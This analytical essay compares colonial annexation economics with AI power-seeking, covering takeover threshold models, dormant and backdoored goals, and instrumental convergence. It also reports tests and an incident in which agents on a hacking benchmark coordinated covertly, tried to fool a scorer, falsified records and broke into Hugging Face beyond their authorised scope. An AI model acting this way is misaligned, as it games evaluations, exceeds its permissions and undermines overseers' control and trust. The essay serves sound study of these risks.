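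Some restraint predated 1945. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds a practice of non-conquest within nineteenth-century imperialism. This helps explain the partition of Africa, in which European powers relied on treaties to protect their colonies from one another while they conquered the Africans who lived there. Fazal similarly notes that Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later annexed them. The change after 1945 was partly in who counted as a state. When the British burned the capital of Asante, in present-day Ghana, in 1874, they broke no rule that European governments recognised, but by 1965 an invader of Ghana would have been attacking a member of the United Nations.

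### Has conquest returned?

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and other governments responded mostly with sanctions. In February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country, and that September it declared four more regions annexed, although it did not fully control any of them. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal calls the invasion an outlier, because few states since 1945 have tried to take over an entire country. She expects more small seizures, which other governments are more likely to tolerate, and thinks these could damage the norm against conquest more than a single enormous violation would.

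Her other recent example is Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, which drew little response. Nearly every government already regarded the region as part of Azerbaijan, though, so it is a doubtful case of conquest. The excuses that violators still make are better evidence about the norm. President Putin, for instance, denied that Ukraine was a real state, which at least implies that conquering a real one would need some other justification.

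The record since 1918 suggests that recent attempts at conquest are more a continuation than a revival. Altman's book *Taking Territory*, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, or between one and two a year. The motives were often image, domestic politics or the ambitions of officers. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that neither the material value of disputed land nor the ethnic ties of its people explains most escalations since 1945. They trace many seizures to career incentives within armies, where officers gain from being seen to take territory. Officers posted far from home in the 1880s had similar incentives, since they wanted promotion and didn't have to fund the conquests themselves.

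Ukraine partly fits the productivity argument. Russia is much poorer per head than the United States, and it recruited many of its soldiers from prisons and its poorest regions, where people gave up little income by enlisting. But it also had to offer very large bonuses to keep recruits coming, and the war would hardly have made sense as a way to profit. The plan in February 2022 seems to have assumed that Kyiv would fall within days. Fazal notes that Putin badly underestimated how hard Ukrainians would resist, as invaders often do. Governments act on how difficult they expect a conquest to be, so a false belief that it will be easy can lead to war just as better weapons can.

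### Which cost has to fall?

Cheaper victories were not enough to keep strong states annexing territory. For falling costs to encourage annexation, the total cost of taking and holding a territory has to fall, including any punishment by other states and what the same people and money would have earned elsewhere. That total also has to fall relative to the cost of getting the same things peacefully.

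In the 1880s, winning battles and administering territory both took few resources, and the only states that punished annexation were rivals that were also annexing territory. After 1945, winning battles took even fewer resources for the strongest states, but holding territory took more, and trade became easier.

Of these, the cost of holding territory probably did the most to stop rich states from annexing it, since they continued to invade countries but then declined to keep them. In the original three-option example, formal rule was worth 100 a year before costs, and informal control was worth 30 after costs. If higher wages and local resistance raise the cost of administration from 50 to 90, formal rule is worth only 10, less than informal control, even if the war costs nothing. If administration costs 20, the state would annex even if the war cost 49, because formal rule would still be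 worth 31.

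## Would an AI with weak ambitions seek power once it became easy?

A government with a mild interest in a territory could leave it alone for decades and then annex it once it became easy enough to take and hold. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry that an AI system might similarly cooperate with people while seizing power looked difficult and stop cooperating once it looked easy, without any change in its goals.

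They worry most about a takeover, in which one or more AI systems seize control that humans did not intend to give them. Their usual argument starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that power and resources are useful for many different final goals, so agents with different goals may all seek them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the best-known version in 2012. For example, more computers and money would help an AI whether its goal was to cure a disease or to make paperclips, and being switched off would prevent it from pursuing either goal.

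This gives an AI a reason to want power, but such reasons are very common. The French government had a reason to want the West African interior in the 1850s but stayed out.

### Five parts of the decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what else must be true before an AI would act on such a reason. The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world, and care far enough ahead for a takeover to help achieve it. An AI that only wants to fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer than that.

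An AI that meets these conditions compares its best plan for taking over with its best peaceful option, the most attractive course open to it that does not involve seizing power. Carlsmith breaks the comparison into five parts:

- satisfaction, or how much the AI values its best peaceful option
- ambition, or how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful takeover
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
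- its chance of success, as it estimates it
- its aversion to failure, or how bad it would find an attempt that failed

Carlsmith revised the framework in 2025 in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, which applies it to an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Any one of several reasons could be enough to stop her: she might like her job, have little use for the money, think stealing is wrong, doubt that the hack would work or fear prison.

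Much of the older writing on AI risk, including Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, contains little discussion of most of these factors. Carlsmith traces this to an assumption that a superintelligent AI could take over very easily, with almost no risk of failure and by many routes. If so, the AI's aversion to failure hardly matters. Inhibitions matter less too, because an AI with many routes can probably find one that breaks none of its rules. Its choice then depends mainly on whether it would like having taken over even slightly more than its best peaceful option.

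In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows that a takeover would need to have almost no downside for the AI. Even a 1 percent risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip would make the plan look much worse. What the AI gains also has to be worth having. Someone might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no use for it if they could win it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

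It is uncertain whether takeover will ever be that easy. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities rise very fast. But the first superintelligent AI would arrive in a world that already contained many slightly weaker ones, and people could use some of them to guard against it. This would make a takeover by one AI harder, though people would then depend on those weaker AIs not joining the takeover.

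### A threshold for takeover

Suppose an AI values its best peaceful option at 10 and a failed takeover at −90, because people would shut it down afterwards. Its inhibitions take 0.5 off the value of a successful takeover. Let p be its chance of success and A its ambition. It attempts a takeover when

p(A − 0.5) − 90(1 − p) > 10

which rearranges to p > 100/(A + 89.5). An AI with weak ambitions, for which A is 11, therefore acts only when its chance of success is above 99.5 percent. An AI for which A is 100 acts above about 53 percent. The table gives the expected value of an attempt, which has to exceed 10.

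| Chance of success | Weak ambition (A = 11) | Strong ambition (A = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −39.8 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 80.6 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 97.6 |
| 99.9% | 10.4 | 99.3 |

This is the same kind of threshold as for annexation. Having taken over corresponds to formal rule, and the best peaceful option to informal control or staying out. The gap between A and the expected value in the table, which comes from the risk of failure and the inhibitions, corresponds to the cost of annexation. Success is worth only 1 more than the peaceful option to the weakly ambitious AI, so the gap has to fall below 1 before it acts. At a 90 percent chance of success, the gap is still about 10.6. For the strongly ambitious AI, it only has to fall below 90.

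At a 40 percent chance of success, both AIs cooperate, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour alone. The same was true of governments that stayed on the African coast before 1880.

But a slight obstacle can be enough to stop a weakly ambitious AI from attempting a takeover, even when success is guaranteed. If the value of the peaceful option rises from 10 to 10.6, the AI won't make the attempt, because success is worth only 10.5 to it after accounting for its inhibitions. Raising its inhibitions from 0.5 to 1.1 would have the same effect. For the strongly ambitious AI, the better peaceful option raises the chance of success it requires only from 52.8 to 53.1 percent.

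Improving the peaceful option deters a takeover only if the AI would lose the improvement by taking over. Extra computing time would not qualify, because an AI that ruled the world could take computers for itself, so success would gain value along with the peaceful option. In one of Carlsmith's examples that does qualify, someone wants to spend the week with her family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world to make quite sure of the paperclip would mean spending a month away from home, hacking, so she stays with her family and accepts a little doubt about the paperclip.

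The peaceful option can also get worse. If the developers decide to retrain the AI, and this lowers the value of cooperating from 10 to 5, the weakly ambitious AI seeks power when its chance of success is above 94.5 percent, instead of 99.5 percent. In the colonial model, this corresponds to a breakdown of informal control.

### What could "dormant goal" mean?

A dormant goal is a goal or disposition in an AI system that does not show in its behaviour under present conditions. People use the term for at least four things, only some of which resemble the latent motives of colonial governments.

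The weakly ambitious AI has a preference for power that other considerations outweigh. It need not be hiding anything, and it might admit to the preference if asked. This preference most closely matches a latent motive like that of Faidherbe, who wrote down his plans for the West African interior.

An AI might instead want power strongly and hide this so that nobody retrains it. Hiding it takes effort and planning, so the aim already affects what the AI does, even though an observer sees only good behaviour. King Leopold may be the closest colonial parallel, though his broken promise of free trade in the Congo doesn't prove that he never meant to keep it.

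An AI might also have a disposition to seek power that only a cue sets off. For example, somebody might have trained it to behave normally until it meets a certain phrase or date. Such an AI need not weigh costs and benefits, so it might attempt something hopeless when the cue appears and ignore an easy opportunity when it doesn't. This is unlike any colonial motive, unless the cue is the easy opportunity itself. An AI disposed to take whatever was easy to take would fit Headrick's suggestion that having the power to coerce people tempts those who have it to use it.

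Finally, an AI with no previous interest in power might work out that power would help with an ordinary task. Inspecting the AI beforehand would not reveal this desire, because it would not exist yet. Britain came to want Uganda in much the same way, as a new desire that grew out of its older, constant concern for Egypt and the route to India.

Making takeover harder should restrain an AI in all of these cases except the one with a cue. Questioning the AI helps in fewer cases. It might reveal an outweighed preference, but an AI concealing its aim would lie, and one not yet given the relevant task could honestly deny wanting power.

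### Is power-seeking the default?

The threshold model assumes that an AI has at least some ambition. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that instrumental convergence shows this, because power can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, since trying would take up their time and probably fail.

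Gallow imagines a superintelligent AI called Sia and draws its desires at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts with different expected results, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, so there is no general tendency to prefer seizing resources over gardening. But over a series of choices, Sia is more likely to favour acts that leave less to chance, to keep its desires as they are, and to make choices that allow it more choices later.

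These tendencies may be slight. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but very few say either. Keeping choices open can also mean risking death. Gallow calculates that Sia will probably play a round of Russian roulette if surviving it brings another choice and the safe option ends the game. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the tendency to keep one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

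Gallow also objects to the idea that costs fall as intelligence rises. A cost is something an agent does not want, so saying that power would cost Sia little assumes something about what Sia wants. If Sia's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, even an effortless takeover would be costly, because it would delay the milk. Gallow seems right about inhibitions and the aversion to failure, which depend on what an AI wants. But a more capable AI would be more likely to succeed whatever it wanted, so one part of the cost does fall with capability.

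Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, including results that depend partly on chance. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But real choices usually involve giving up one ability to gain another, and then it may not be possible to rank the positions by power in this way.

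Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first option, because it is then certain to get something it likes, while the second would give it a five in six chance. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a one in two chance of getting that outcome instead of one in three. We therefore can't say which option an agent would regard as more powerful without knowing something about its goals.

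This difficulty disappears as power becomes absolute. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it would in any other position. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents, unless they could already expect to do very well peacefully or seeking power had very serious drawbacks. Where many powerful agents hold one another in check, instrumental convergence predicts much less. This agrees with Carlsmith's analysis, which starts from a quite different point.

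Power need not come at anyone's expense, either, because one person's power threatens another's only when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them could have changed the order, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

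Some researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading attempt, a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an AI moves between states and collects a reward in each. It can, for example, enter a room that contains several states, or shut down and stay shut down. For any set of rewards, more of the possible ways to assign them to states favour entering the room than shutting down, because the room has more states that could receive the highest reward. Turner and colleagues infer that AIs will tend to resist shutdown, and conjecture that they will also gather resources at the expense of others.

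Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is much less than disempowering humanity, since an AI might keep its options open in order to save whales. He also suggests replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, where it counts sheep. By the same method of counting, most arrangements of rewards would then favour counting sheep. Either this simple change solves the problem, or the number of arrangements is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

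The counting also leaves out how agents come to have their values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rob her, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates far more ways of assigning values that would lead to crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

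According to Thorstad, the case for catastrophe requires that many AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good test of Carlsmith's framework because success is guaranteed and the money would be useful, so only inhibition determines whether he robs the bank.

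The usual reply to Thorstad is that a very capable AI would find a way round its inhibitions. For example, an AI with a rule against lying might mislead people in a way that didn't count as lying under its own definition. How well this reply works depends on the kind of inhibition. A ban on particular acts leaves other routes open, and a more capable AI will find more of them. But if the AI dislikes the harm to people, it will object to every route that harms them, so greater capability helps only if it finds a harmless route.

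Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states can seek power and still place a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want power too weakly to destroy humanity for it. That possibility is more reassuring about extinction than about takeover. European governments in Africa rarely set out to exterminate the people they conquered, but they did deprive them of independence.

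### Does training make the difference?

Developers train an AI, and training favours some motives over others, so its goals are not drawn at random. Carlsmith repeats a comparison he heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but nobody concludes from this that a car probably won't work. Thorstad adds that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and understand ordinary moral objections. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave the right reasons.

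A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act given a real opportunity. Training can also go wrong in ways that stay hidden until conditions change. Thorstad discusses an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that this was a very simple system, and that no known failure of this kind comes close to a wish to disempower humanity.

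More generally, developers can reward only the behaviour they see. If takeover was never possible during training, an AI with weak ambitions and an AI with none would have behaved identically, and the developers would have rewarded both. This limits Garfinkel's comparison, because engineers can drive a car on the roads it will use, but developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world and watch what it does. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether training can select motives well enough. Tarsney notes that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

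### Could trade remain the better option?

An AI could also get much of what it wants by working for it. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them, without paying for a war or risking defeat. Even an easy takeover would be a mistake if it left the AI with even one paperclip fewer than peace would. The opportunity cost that restrained rich countries after 1945 applies here too, since computers that an AI uses to fight people can't design products to sell at the same time.

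At present no AI can make such a bargain on its own account, because the law treats it as its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think this is dangerous. A company has every reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has every reason to prevent that. They represent the conflict with these payoffs:

| | AIs attack | AIs hold back |
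|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Like the race for closed colonial markets, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with a payoff of 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment adds little, because they already expect people to shut them down. An agreement not to fight would be worthless, because the winner of a fight would control the courts.

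Salib and Goldstein therefore propose to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make small bargains that courts could enforce, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them would be worth 5,001 to each, more than either could gain by attacking.

Even with trade, an AI that expects people to attack does better by attacking first, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. But trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, which a credible promise can solve. Britain probably faced a similar problem over African markets.

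The sum also assumes that the two sides care as much about distant bargains as about the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more bargains were needed, but this is wrong if the discount rate is constant. If each bargain is worth 1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to only 300. For the total to pass 5,000, each bargain must lose less than 0.06 percent. With one bargain a day, that is a discount of about 20 percent a year. A patient AI would discount the future by much less than that, but an AI that expected its developers to replace it within months might discount it by more.

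Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Europeans partitioned Africa after some four hundred years of trading on the West African coast.

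Some experts also fear that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible with AI rights as without them, provided that the law balanced those rights against human ones and guaranteed due process. In the threshold model, an off-switch makes a takeover less likely to succeed, but the prospect of shutdown makes the peaceful option worse for the AI. Due process might reduce this second effect for an AI that expected to behave well.

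### When humans have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer, because AIs would then do best to seize what humans own. They limit the argument to AIs of moderate power and exclude those that could reliably overpower humanity. People could sell their land and minerals only until the AIs had bought them all. After that, peace would depend on the value of human work.

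Human work could keep some value even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose an AI needs one minute for a filing job that takes a person an hour. If the AI can earn $50 in that minute by designing chips, and the person will do the filing for $20, the AI gains $30 by hiring the person. Economists call this comparative advantage, but the gain depends on AI time being scarce. If another minute of AI time costs only $5 to supply, nobody will pay a person more than $5 for the job.

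In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the authors answered that this depends partly on cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards services whose productivity grows slowly. People might still earn a living from such services if they remained better at some of them or if AIs had more valuable things to do.

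*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens as AIs come to need people less. Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose also that a fifth is enough to keep people working. If an AI alone can produce 70 percent of what it could produce with human help, it will give up as much as 30 percent of the resources to keep that help, and a bargain can leave people better off than they were before AI. If it can produce 90 percent alone, it will give up at most 10 percent, which is too little to leave people as well off as they were.

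People could still have leverage if they could hurt the AI. In this example, a good bargain with an AI that needs no help is possible only if people can destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. A fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of that output as the AI becomes more capable.

None of this requires a war, since both sides may prefer the bargain to fighting even though it leaves people poorer than they were before AI. The AI would then have something close to informal control and might see little point in a takeover. Mohseni also cites the researcher Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. That may be true if the AI and the people want different things, but people occupy land and use energy that an AI could use itself.

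Mohseni finds that once people have no leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. The care required depends on its ambitions. If its goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it as it grows more capable, the care required approaches perfect alignment with human interests. An AI with weak ambitions would not fit that assumption. In the earlier example, taking over was worth only 1 to it before counting its inhibitions, so an aversion of 1.1 to harming people would restrain it however capable it became.

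But AIs with modest goals might not remain the most common kind. Mohseni also considers a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. The variants that care about people then last only while something reliably penalises the others, such as developers retiring them or customers going elsewhere.

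## What do tests and incidents show about AI systems given cheap opportunities?

Whether AI systems would seek power once it became easy depends on whether power is becoming easier for them to get, and whether the same system behaves differently when it does. By late 2026, breaking into a computer network, one useful step towards power, had become much easier. There is less evidence about behaviour. In the best-documented case, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) joined a break-in within hours of its becoming easy, but they seem to have done it mainly to pass a test.

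### What a break-in costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models before and after release. In December 2026 it published results for three OpenAI models that had tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this was its hardest such test so far. AISI had left a weak route into earlier networks but left none in Zero Energy, to see whether a model could discover one by itself.

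| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median cost fell by about 60 percent between the two Astra versions. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. As recently as April, no publicly released model had finished AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. AISI thinks Sol might have got into Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or different instructions, so what that would have cost is unknown.

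Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit such work. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. But the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what they can do.

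These results show only a gain in ability. AISI gave the models the goal of breaking in, so their success is not evidence that they would do it unasked.

A perfect record over twelve runs is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. The weakly ambitious AI in the earlier threshold example acted only when its chance of success was above 99.5 percent. Showing that a model was that reliable would take about 600 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to a single network with nobody guarding it.

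### Breaking in and keeping control

The $168 covers the computing needed to get into one network once. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to get into many networks, avoid notice, and keep its access while people changed passwords and disconnected machines. It would also need computers to run on, which usually belong to somebody who can switch them off.

Suppose lasting control requires 20 networks, and each attempt has an independent 95 percent chance of succeeding unnoticed. The chance that all 20 succeed unnoticed is only 36 percent. At $168 each, the attempts would cost a trivial $3,360. Cutting the price to $10 each would leave the chance at 36 percent, because it would not reduce the risk of detection.

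AI models are getting better at breaking into computer systems. In tests that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). But a model can get better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden, and AISI's test could not measure stealth because no security staff were watching the network. Similarly, modern rifles helped Kitchener's army win the battle of Omdurman much more than they helped it control the Sudan afterwards.

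The comparison with annexation is loose in one respect, because colonial governments paid for their own wars, whereas a developer or customer pays for an AI's computing. Cheaper computing therefore helps the AI mainly by letting it make more attempts before anyone objects to the expense.

### Ability and willingness

Break-ins can become more common even if AI systems are no more willing to attempt them. Suppose an older model attempts an unauthorised break-in on 20 percent of its runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, so 2 percent of its runs end in a break-in. If a newer model tries just as often but succeeds nine times in ten, the figure rises to 18 percent. If the newer model also tries more often, its aims may have changed, or it may have the same aims and be responding to better chances of success, as the falling-cost explanation would predict.

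Models could also become less willing to misbehave as they become more able to. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol but also better at staying within the scope its users have authorised. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, points to independent tests in which Astra exceeded its scope. Both could be right, since Astra may exceed its scope less often than Sol but still do so sometimes. The two models differ in training as well as ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of easier opportunities.

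*PropensityBench* (2025) tries to separate a model's willingness to do harm from its ability. It gives the model simulated tools, some harmful, and records which ones it uses. The tools work when called, so a model that couldn't do the harmful thing unaided can still choose to do it. Models with safety training rarely pick a harmful option when nothing is at stake, so the test adds pressure, such as a shortage of resources, a time limit or an urgent mission.

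In the terms used for colonial governments, this pressure makes the peaceful option worse, because doing the job properly becomes harder while the harmful tool stays as easy to use as before. The test is therefore closer to Egypt in 1882, when informal control broke down, than to the arrival of better rifles. If a model chose the harmful tool in 5 percent of relaxed scenarios and 40 percent of urgent ones, we would learn that pressure to finish the job can outweigh whatever restrains the model from using the tool. The simplest description would be that the model followed an instruction too far. To learn about cheap opportunities, researchers would have to keep the pressure the same and vary how well the harmful tool worked, or how likely the model was to be caught.

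### Did training change what the model wanted?

Comparing an early and a late version of a model raises another problem for explanations that assume constant aims, because training may have changed the model's aims in between. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its users want or to get high scores from the grader.

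A model that is trying to please its grader is hard to tell apart from one that is trying to do what users want, because graders usually reward what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) gives an example from programming. Suppose researchers convince a model that the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways of writing a loop, and the model starts writing loops that way. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that its users prefer the same style.

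Their solution is to teach the model that the grader's preferences differ from the user's or developer's, and see which it follows. They train it further on invented documents that treat those preferences as facts, so the test doesn't need to mention them. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

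This is evidence that training created a goal. The goal was largely dormant, since nobody would notice it while the grader rewarded what the user wanted. A conflict between the two exposed it, and power had not become any easier to gain. Pursuing a high score is also very different from trying to rule people, although a model that pursued one strongly enough would have a reason to seize control of the grading.

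The result weakens the constant-aims explanation only when comparing models from different stages of training. Once developers stop training a model, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same, so a change in its behaviour has to come from its circumstances. But if a later version takes an opportunity that an earlier one did not take, a change in aims could be the reason.

### The Hugging Face break-in

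In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave one another messages. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

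In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined more than 70,000 of the messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model that later failed to get into AISI's network on its own could therefore still take part in an attack once other agents had found a way in.

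About 20 percent of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack when one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, more than 90 percent had joined. The models and their tasks stayed the same, so this is the closest the case comes to an experiment on the effect of opportunity. It suggests that the agents' behaviour changed a great deal when the attack became easier.

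It was a poor experiment, however. Other agents were calling for help and handing out assignments at the same time, so some may have joined because another agent told them to. Most of the agents on the board had also already been trying to cheat. The 700 were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched, and nobody knows what the rest would have done with the same opportunity.

Some agents explicitly weighed the risks of their plans. One had prepared a way to interfere with the scoring of its own task, but dropped the plan after estimating that it had less than a 5 percent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of making the task fail. Agents also recruited others for risky experiments, and looked for those that had nearly used up the computing allowed for their tasks. These agents had little left to lose, so using them meant giving up little, as it did for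 France when it sent Senegalese riflemen to war.

The agents kept their access only briefly. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Many of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early the next day, apparently because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some noticed that their access no longer worked, and one decided to wait. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack and used computing worth about $400,000, most of it on AI agents that read the records for them.

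### Why did the agents care about the scorer?

The agents hardly needed to break into anything. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they had found a way within four hours to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer they expected. They were acting on a false belief, like the Europeans who trusted the stories of the Congo's riches.

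Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
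| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason in about 60 of the 100 cases, and solutions or records were the main reason in about 30. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, although The Decoder, following OpenAI's first account, had reported that they broke in to steal solutions.

An agent that wants to pass its test has reason to be interested in the scorer. An agent that wanted power for its own sake should have valued Hugging Face's computers whether or not they held clues about scoring. The most active organiser of the cheating hoped the company's systems were connected to the test. It seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of compute instead.

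The agents' reasoning is fairly good evidence of these motives, because they showed little interest in disguising it, even though they worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their actions. Like the Foreign Office's confidential papers of 1884, the reasoning was apparently not meant to persuade an outside reader. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

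Even so, wanting to pass a test led many agents to seek much more general kinds of power, as instrumental convergence predicts. Two-thirds of the sample wanted shared computers or login details, and by 13 July agents had administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. The desire for such access could have been new, like Britain's desire for Uganda.

Some agents also gave up their own chances for the group. One still had a large computing allowance but believed it had disqualified itself by seeing a flag too early. Others urged it to end its run so that they could learn about the scorer, and it agreed, reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero. It doesn't seem to have had a strong drive to preserve itself. Such sacrifices are also some evidence against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score, though most of the agents that made them thought they had little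 score left to lose. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had sometimes worked together in training, which may explain why they helped one another.

The case is best described as agents following an instruction too far, though not because they misunderstood it. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, and the agents knew this. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They kept the goal they had been given but disregarded its limits. One of the investigators discussed the case on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post similarly suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that.

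Inhibitions stopped very few of the agents. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using access it should not have had. Ethical concerns also stopped a plan to email a researcher asking for private data, but the attack continued. In Carlsmith's framework, these inhibitions mostly concerned particular acts, so they did not rule out other methods.

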